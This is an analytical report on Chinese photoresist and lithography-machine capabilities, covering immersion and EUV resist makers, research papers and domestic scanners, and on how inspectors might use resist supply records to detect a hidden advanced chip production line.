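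Company sales support the low estimate for ArF resist. Nata's resist revenue of just over 20 million yuan in 2025 was about 0.6% of what China spent on ArF resist. But the estimate could soon be out of date. If all of Dinglong's latest orders were for ArF resist at its top price, they would be worth nearly 45 million yuan, about 1% of the 4.5 billion yuan that Chinese fabs are expected to spend on ArF resist in 2026. Some of the orders are for KrF resist, so Dinglong's actual share is lower, but Dinglong and Nata together may well pass 1%.

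TrendForce reports that Red Avenue's KrF resist holds over 40% of the domestic market. This is much more likely to be a share of the KrF resist sold by Chinese companies than of everything Chinese fabs spend on KrF resist. Forty percent of that spending would be almost 1 billion yuan a year, which is more than all Chinese makers' sales of every kind of wafer resist if self-supply is about 10%.

World market shares also make it unlikely that Chinese makers already supply 40% of the resist Chinese fabs use. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, DuPont, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm have about 85% of the global resist market, according to TrendForce. Chinese fabs account for about 31% of world spending on wafer resist, so supplying 40% of that would give Chinese makers about 12% of the world market. Only 3% would be left for Sumitomo Chemical, Merck, Dongjin and everyone else.

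Even if China did reach 40% self-supply, its fabs could still depend on Japan for immersion resist. In 2025, 40% of resist spending was 2.8 billion yuan. Chinese companies could have reached this by supplying all the older grades and about 70% of the KrF, without selling any ArF resist. An inspector should therefore ignore headline self-supply rates and ask for the rate for immersion resist alone.

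The same spending figures suggest that China uses more resist than the scanner count implied. At Dinglong's top price, 3.5 billion yuan would buy about 290,000 litres of ArF resist, compared with the earlier estimate of 120,000 to 240,000 litres of immersion resist. Dry ArF resist explains part of the difference, and foreign suppliers may charge more than Dinglong, in which case the same spending would buy less. But if the higher figure is closer to the truth, the small hidden line's 900 litres would be about 0.3% of national use.

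### What a hidden line could get at home

Dinglong could make enough resist for either line. The small immersion line needs at most about 240 one-gallon bottles a year, and Dinglong delivered hundreds of gallons to two customers within a few months of opening its new plant. The large line's 2,850 bottles a year would take up less than 4% of the plant's capacity, although some of that capacity is for KrF.

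Dinglong has nearly 30 resists in customer testing. If each went to two fabs, at one bottle per fab per quarter, the samples would total about 20 bottles a month, as much as the small line needs. A hidden line could not run on samples alone, because the bottles would contain many different resists, most of them unsuitable. But a few extra bottles labelled as samples would not look unusual.

The orders would also be hard to see in Dinglong's accounts. At Dinglong's top price, the small line's resist would cost about 11 million yuan a year, while the company's total revenue was 2.47 billion yuan in 2025. An order of that size would be much easier to see at Nata, where it would equal about half of the resist revenue.

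The harder question is how many working chips the line would lose by using Chinese resist. A standard model assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

Y = Y₀ × e^(−A × n × d)

Y₀ is the yield with good foreign resist, A is the die area in square centimetres, n is the number of coats, and d is the number of extra fatal defects per square centimetre from each coat of Chinese resist. The table uses a 7 cm² die, 30 coats and a starting yield of 50%, for the small line of 5,000 wafers a month.

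| Extra fatal defects per cm² per coat | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Two-die AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38 | 1.1 million |
| 0.001 | 41% | 31 | 920,000 |
| 0.005 | 17% | 13 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5 | 140,000 |
| 0.05 | about 0.001% | almost none | about 30 |

No public figure exists for the defects that Chinese immersion resist causes at 7 nm, so it is impossible to say which row is closest. In the model, output falls steeply as defects increase. With 0.01 extra defects, a commercial fab would go out of business, but the line would still make more than five times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Even with a starting yield of 20%, it would make about 56,000 a year. With 0.05 extra defects, it would make almost none.

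The model also applies only if the resist can print every feature. If contacts or cuts come out closed or in the wrong shape, every die on the wafer fails, and the line would produce no working chips however many wafers it processed. This is a more serious risk for Chinese resist than a moderately higher defect rate, because public evidence of its performance extends only to 28 nm at best.

A hidden line could reduce both risks by using Chinese resist only where the patterns are coarse. In the earlier layer count for SMIC's N+3 process, about 12 of the 30 to 43 immersion coats print starting lines or coarser wiring and vias, with pitches of roughly 80 nm or more. A good 28 nm resist should work for most of these. The line could save smuggled or diverted Japanese resist for the contacts, vias and cuts in the finest layers.

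If the fab needed 30 coats in all, this would cut its use of foreign resist by 40%, from about 20 bottles a month to 12. Inspectors who relied on foreign deliveries would have a smaller discrepancy to find. They also could no longer assume that a fab's foreign resist should match its wafer output, because the fab could have made up any shortfall with resist from Dinglong or Nata.

As with foreign resist, the operators of a hidden line could copy settings from a declared fab, in this case one that had openly approved a Dinglong resist for a 28 nm layer. They would still have to adapt those settings to finer patterns, and would find out fairly quickly from a batch of spoiled wafers whether the attempt was hopeless.

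At the end of 2026, a hidden line could probably buy enough Chinese immersion resist for its easier layers, and perhaps for a poor version of the whole process. There is no public evidence that it could match SMIC's current yields without Japanese resist.

### Evidence that Chinese resist had caught up

A new factory would be weak evidence that the gap had closed, because it might run well below capacity, as Dinglong's plants for other materials do. The number of approved products is somewhat better evidence, but a fab can approve a resist as a backup and rarely use it. Repeat orders are more convincing, especially if a fab buys the same immersion resist every month and needs less Japanese resist.

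Dinglong's accounts don't yet show sales on that scale. The part of its business that includes resist brought in 65 million yuan in the first four months of 2026, 8% less than a year earlier, even though the new plant had opened in March. That total also includes chip-packaging materials and printer-cartridge chips, so resist sales must have been smaller. Chinese makers would need sales of about 450 million yuan to supply a tenth of China's ArF market in 2026.

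The layers a fab used Chinese resist for would matter a great deal. Using it for the coarse starting lines of a 7 nm chip carries little risk. Contacts and cuts are the hardest immersion work, so using it there would show that the fab had accepted it for the most demanding layers. Taking finished chips apart wouldn't reveal which layers used it, because the resist is removed during manufacturing. Inspectors would need the fab's list of approved materials or test results from the supplier.

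Orders from abroad would be good evidence of the general quality of Chinese immersion resist. Chinese fabs have political reasons to buy domestic resist, but a fab in Taiwan or South Korea would choose a Chinese product only if it performed well or was so much cheaper that the risk seemed worth taking. Dinglong is planning a factory in Malaysia, but for polishing materials rather than resist.

A real halt in Japanese deliveries would be the clearest test of whether SMIC can make 7 nm chips with Chinese resist. If SMIC were still making them in similar numbers after its stored resist had expired, and plants run by JSR and the other suppliers outside Japan had not made up the difference, it would have to be using Chinese resist. If output fell sharply, the size of the fall would show how much SMIC still depended on Japan.

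All of this evidence would appear only once Chinese resist was good enough for commercial production. A hidden line that accepted lower yields could use the resist sooner.

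## Chinese EUV resist research and domestic lithography machines

Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners in production, so a Chinese maker of EUV resist has almost no domestic customers. University groups still study these resists, and a state-backed programme is trying to build EUV scanners. If the scanners are ready before Chinese resist is, the fabs will have to import resist, and outsiders could count those imports. There will be no such imports if both are ready at the same time.

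### Laboratory results

In July 2025 *Science Advances* published a paper on a new EUV resist from Tsinghua University in Beijing. TrendForce's *Tsinghua University Breaks Ground on EUV Photoresist in China's Semiconductor Push* (2025) explains that the polymer's main chain contains tellurium, a heavy element that absorbs EUV light more strongly than tin does. The bonds between tellurium and oxygen are weak, so the light cuts the chain and the exposed parts dissolve. The resist uses no photoacid generator, which can spread unevenly and release acid that drifts and blurs the pattern.

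The anonymous blog post *Tsinghua University team develops ideal extreme ultraviolet photoresist material* says the resist printed 18 nm lines with an edge roughness of 1.97 nm at a dose of 13.1 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). Neither TrendForce nor the post identifies the exposure tool.

Commercial EUV resists often need 30 mJ/cm² or more. At 13.1 mJ/cm², about 2,900 photons reach a square 18 nm on each side. If the film absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed typically varies by about 4% from square to square. Stronger absorption reduces this variation, so it is especially important in a sensitive resist, which is exposed to fewer photons.

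The resist is still a long way from being a product. A fab would want it to print contact holes as well as lines, across whole wafers and with very few defects. The fab would also worry that tellurium could contaminate other machines, or escape as a gas in the scanner and settle on the mirrors.

In a 2025 paper from Peking University, *Cryo-electron tomography reconstructs polymer in liquid film for fab-compatible lithography*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues studied how a commercially available resist behaves in developer. They froze developer containing dissolved resist, imaged it from many angles with an electron microscope and combined the images into a three-dimensional map. About 80% of the polymer had gathered at the surface of the liquid, where the chains tangled into particles averaging about 30 nm across. Roughly a fifth of the particles were over 40 nm, large enough to bridge the gap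 between two lines.

The team raised the post-exposure bake temperature from 95 °C to 105 °C, which loosened the tangles. They also kept the wafer covered with liquid throughout development, so the polymer stayed at the liquid's surface until the machine spun it off. One untreated 300 mm wafer had 6,617 defects, and the changes cut the number by more than 99%.

That wafer had about 9.4 defects per square centimetre, and a 99% cut would leave about 0.09. In the yield model used earlier for Chinese immersion resist, 0.05 extra fatal defects per coat left almost no working chips. Many of the defects Zheng and colleagues counted may not be fatal, but the comparison shows how clean a production process has to be.

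Zheng and colleagues exposed their resist with a 193 nm laser or an electron beam, not with EUV light. Their method is therefore most relevant to immersion lithography, where it could help a fab reduce defects with a resist it already buys, possibly a Chinese one.

Other Chinese groups are working on resists made of small molecules or metal clusters. In *Nonchemically-Amplified Molecular Resists Based on Calixarene Derivatives Enabling 14 nm Half-Pitch Nanolithography*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made resists by attaching light-sensitive groups directly to calixarenes, which are cup-shaped molecules much smaller than a polymer chain. The version with two such groups per molecule worked better than the one with four. Bonds between its molecules stiffened the film and helped keep narrow lines from collapsing.

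Li, Zhu and colleagues studied clusters of metal and oxygen atoms in *Halogenated Metal-Organic Clusters for High-Resolution Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Resists* (2026). These clusters are related to the metal-oxide resists that JSR and Inpria sell. In June 2026 ECUST, a university in Shanghai, announced two more papers on metal clusters and said that researchers still didn't systematically understand how the organic part of a cluster affects its sensitivity.

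| Work | Material | Exposure | Dose | Finest features | Edge roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, 2025 | Tellurium-based polymer | EUV | 13.1 mJ/cm² | 18 nm | 1.97 nm |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | Commercial chemically amplified resist | 193 nm laser or electron beam | About 34 mJ (laser) | 38–40 nm | – |
| Peng and colleagues, 2025 | Calixarene | EUV | – | 14 nm | 1.7 nm |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Metal-organic clusters | EUV | – | Under 20 nm | Under 2 nm |

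Dashes mark missing figures. The roughness values are hard to compare because some researchers quote one standard deviation and others three. A resolution figure also means little without the dose, because of the trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity.

A resist maker would then have to reproduce the same recipe in large batches. TrendForce's *Joint Team Led by Shanghai AI Lab Cracks Stable Production Challenge* (2026) reports that a Chinese team announced a breakthrough in producing photoresist consistently. If the method works at factory scale, it could matter more for supply than another record for printing narrow lines.

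### Where Chinese teams get exposure time

Chemists can't develop an EUV resist using 193 nm light alone, because EUV acts mainly through the electrons it knocks loose. An electron beam is a closer substitute, and Peng and colleagues used one to compare their two molecules before turning to EUV. But electron-beam tests don't measure how well the film absorbs EUV photons, or how much the photons' random arrival roughens the lines.

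Chinese groups can get EUV light at the Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility, where electrons circling in a large ring give off intense radiation. *Latest developments in EUV photoresist evaluation capability at Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility* (2023) describes a beamline there that prints stripes with a half-pitch of 15 nm. It uses interference lithography, in which two beams cross on the resist and form a pattern of light and dark stripes:

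half-pitch = λ / (4 sin θ)

Here θ is the angle between each beam and a line perpendicular to the wafer. With 13.5 nm light, an angle of 13° gives the 15 nm half-pitch.

Some Chinese resist has probably gone to Switzerland for exposure. Three of Peng's co-authors, Vockenhuber, Kazazis and Ekinci, also co-wrote a paper described in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Innovative Photoresist Chemistry Brings Angstrom-Scale Patterning Within Reach* (2025), which describes the work as led by the Swiss research centre PSI. The same three co-wrote *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues, 2024), which calls interference lithography a powerful tool for the early development of EUV resists.

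A test of this kind needs only a few millilitres of resist, so it would never appear in trade figures. Inspectors would learn more about who is developing EUV resist from published papers and beamline bookings.

An interference tool prints repeating patterns over a small area. It can't show whether a resist will print the irregular contacts and cuts of a real chip, or how many defects will appear on a whole wafer. A resist maker needs a scanner to test these things, matched to a machine that coats and develops the wafers. JSR can use imec's EUV scanner in Belgium, but a Chinese maker could hardly count on the same access.

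### The test standard and commercial claims

In October 2025 China's standards agency put a proposed standard, "Test Methods for EUV Photoresists", out for a month of public comment, though DIGITIMES's *China sets first national standard for EUV photoresists* makes the standard sound final. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum, tokenanalyst lists four drafters, none of them a resist company: Shanghai University, Zhangjiang Laboratory, the chipmaker Shanghai Huali and the state scanner maker SMEE.

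The standard is better evidence that China expects to have several resists to compare than that it has EUV machines in the final stages of development. Another forum user argued that China could not have written such a standard without machines at that stage, but the Shanghai beamline could supply the exposures for basic test methods.

In July 2025, TrendForce cited a Chinese financial site as saying that China relied on imports for EUV resist. Tom's Hardware reported in the summer of 2026 that Xuzhou B&C's chairman had given a five-year timeline for China's core advanced resists. If that includes EUV resist, the timeline runs to about 2031.

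A company that says it has delivered EUV samples should be able to say what equipment exposed them. If they were exposed on a beamline, the resist is at an early stage. Repeated orders for full-size wafers would be a much more serious sign, because the buyer would need a working scanner to expose them.

### Domestic immersion machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two unnamed people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The headline's "mass production" overstates the development, which Li (2026) describes in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* as a move towards limited commercial deployment.

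Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports plans for about five lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year from ASML. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna. The first machines are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which will test them on production lines before using them for volume output.

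The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Nobody has shown it in public or published its speed or overlay (how accurately it aligns one layer with the next). Overlay matters especially in multi-patterning, because a small alignment error in any exposure can spoil the finished layer.

SMIC has been testing a related machine since September 2025. The Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008, according to Tom's Hardware, and SMIC was not expected to use it in production before 2027. There have also been false starts, including a 28 nm immersion scanner that SMEE announced in 2023 but that never reached a fab.

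Imported parts limit how many scanners Aishengna can build. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays there held the 2026 total to about five, but another of its articles says it isn't known what Japanese equipment, if any, is inside the machines. The lasers and lenses are the most likely imports. The Chinese company RSLaser has a 193 nm laser, but it is a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm machines.

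A fab also needs a track, the machine that coats the wafer with resist, bakes it and develops it. Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the world market. The Chinese maker Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is aiming for 14 nm. Inspectors could usefully count tracks too, since every scanner needs a matching one.

Tom's Hardware also cites a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the future of AI. The group expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. The news about Aishengna came a month later, but it doesn't clearly contradict the forecast, because the five machines sent out for testing aren't yet commercially viable.

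A hidden line could use machines that aren't commercially viable. If each domestic scanner made 300,000 exposures a year, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for ASML machines in China, the small hidden immersion line would need six scanners and the large one 36. The 2026 machines would not quite be enough for the small line, even if it took all of them from the fabs testing them. The 20 planned for 2027 could equip three small lines.

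For the next few years, though, a state wanting a hidden production line would find it easier to use ASML scanners it already has, which are faster and better tested than domestic machines.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Asia Times reports that the machine fills much of a factory floor and that the team includes former ASML engineers. Huawei coordinates the wider programme. The Chinese government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

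The Washington think tank CNAS warns in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that Beijing has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment. That is a good reason to doubt official announcements, but this account came from reporters investigating a secret project. Asia Times notes that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the reporters' account without disputing that the prototype existed.

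China's EUV light sources are still far too weak for ordinary production. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 W, compared with about 600 W in ASML's production machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15 W source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that this source is three to five years from mass production, or between late 2029 and late 2031. The 90% figure doesn't show how hard the remaining parts are to replace. Jo (2026) also judged that month, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China was well behind.

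A weak source makes each exposure slower but doesn't rule out a small hidden line. If a wafer needs 10 seconds of light from a 600 W source, it needs 60 seconds at 100 W and 400 seconds at 15 W. To make 50,000 exposures a month, the small hidden EUV line described earlier would need eight scanners with 15 W sources running day and night, or just over one with a 100 W source. A resist that needed half the dose would halve those numbers, so a sensitive resist would help China more than TSMC. These figures ignore breakdowns, which are a serious problem for an experimental light source.

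There is also a dispute about whether China has an ASML EUV machine. Asia Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials questioned ASML about this in private meetings that began in April 2026. ASML replied that it knows the location of its 314 working EUV machines and 26 retired ones, and that none is in China. The officials have not published their evidence.

Resist records could help show whether China is running an EUV scanner at full speed. A scanner making a million exposures a year would use 500 to 1,000 litres of EUV resist, and Japan licenses exports of that resist. If China received only research quantities, it probably wasn't running a scanner at that rate, unless it had another source. The records wouldn't reveal engineers taking a machine apart to copy it, because that work needs no resist.

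### Which becomes domestic first

| | Domestic machines | Domestic resist |
|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion, late 2026 | About five planned for the year, for testing | In production use at two chipmakers, node undisclosed |
| ArF immersion, later | 20 planned for 2027; commercially viable 7 nm machine around 2035 | One maker can already produce 330 tonnes a year of KrF and ArF resist |
| EUV, late 2026 | Prototype and weak light sources | Laboratory results |
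| EUV, later | 2028 target, 2030 more likely | Perhaps about 2031 |

For ArF immersion, China seems closer to making enough resist than enough scanners. Even at 20 scanners a year, it would need ten years to replace 200 foreign ones. Dinglong's plants could already make more resist in a year than all Chinese fabs probably use for immersion, though part of that capacity is for KrF. Twenty-five domestic scanners working at the slow rate above would need only 3,750 to 7,500 litres a year. Dinglong's latest orders for KrF and immersion resist total about 3,800 litres.

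Resist quality could still reverse that order. If Chinese resist proves good enough for coarse layers but not for the contacts and cuts of a 7 nm chip, fabs will keep importing small amounts of Japanese resist for years. Those imports would help inspectors detect advanced production if they knew which layers the resist was for, because a 28 nm fab has less need of it.

Otherwise, imported immersion resist will probably disappear from the records while foreign scanners are still running. Inspectors would then do better to track spare parts and service visits. CNAS argues that China's immersion scanners would deteriorate significantly within a year without maintenance from their makers.

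A US bill called the MATCH Act, still in committee in the summer of 2026, would ban that maintenance and sales of new immersion machines. The ban could slow Chinese production, but it would also remove many of the service records that inspectors could use. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs are already preparing by turning to independent engineers and grey-market parts.

For EUV, by contrast, the dates slightly favour imported resist. A machine in 2030 would arrive about a year before a domestic resist in 2031, but either date could easily slip by more than that. Testing a new scanner also favours imports at first, because engineers need a resist they already trust to tell whether a bad pattern comes from the machine or the resist.

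Those early imports would be small. A prototype exposing 50 wafers a day would use about 18 litres a year at 1 mL per coat, or five one-gallon bottles. Inspectors could easily mistake that for a university's research supply. The small hidden EUV line would need at least 300 litres a year, which would be much harder to explain in a country with no declared EUV production.

Once the prototype can expose whole wafers, Chinese resist makers will also have the tool they now lack and could improve their products quickly. They could begin with conventional EUV resists based on the KrF-type polymers that Dinglong already makes, rather than with tellurium or metal-cluster resists. A state willing to accept rough lines and low yields might need imported EUV resist only for the first tests.
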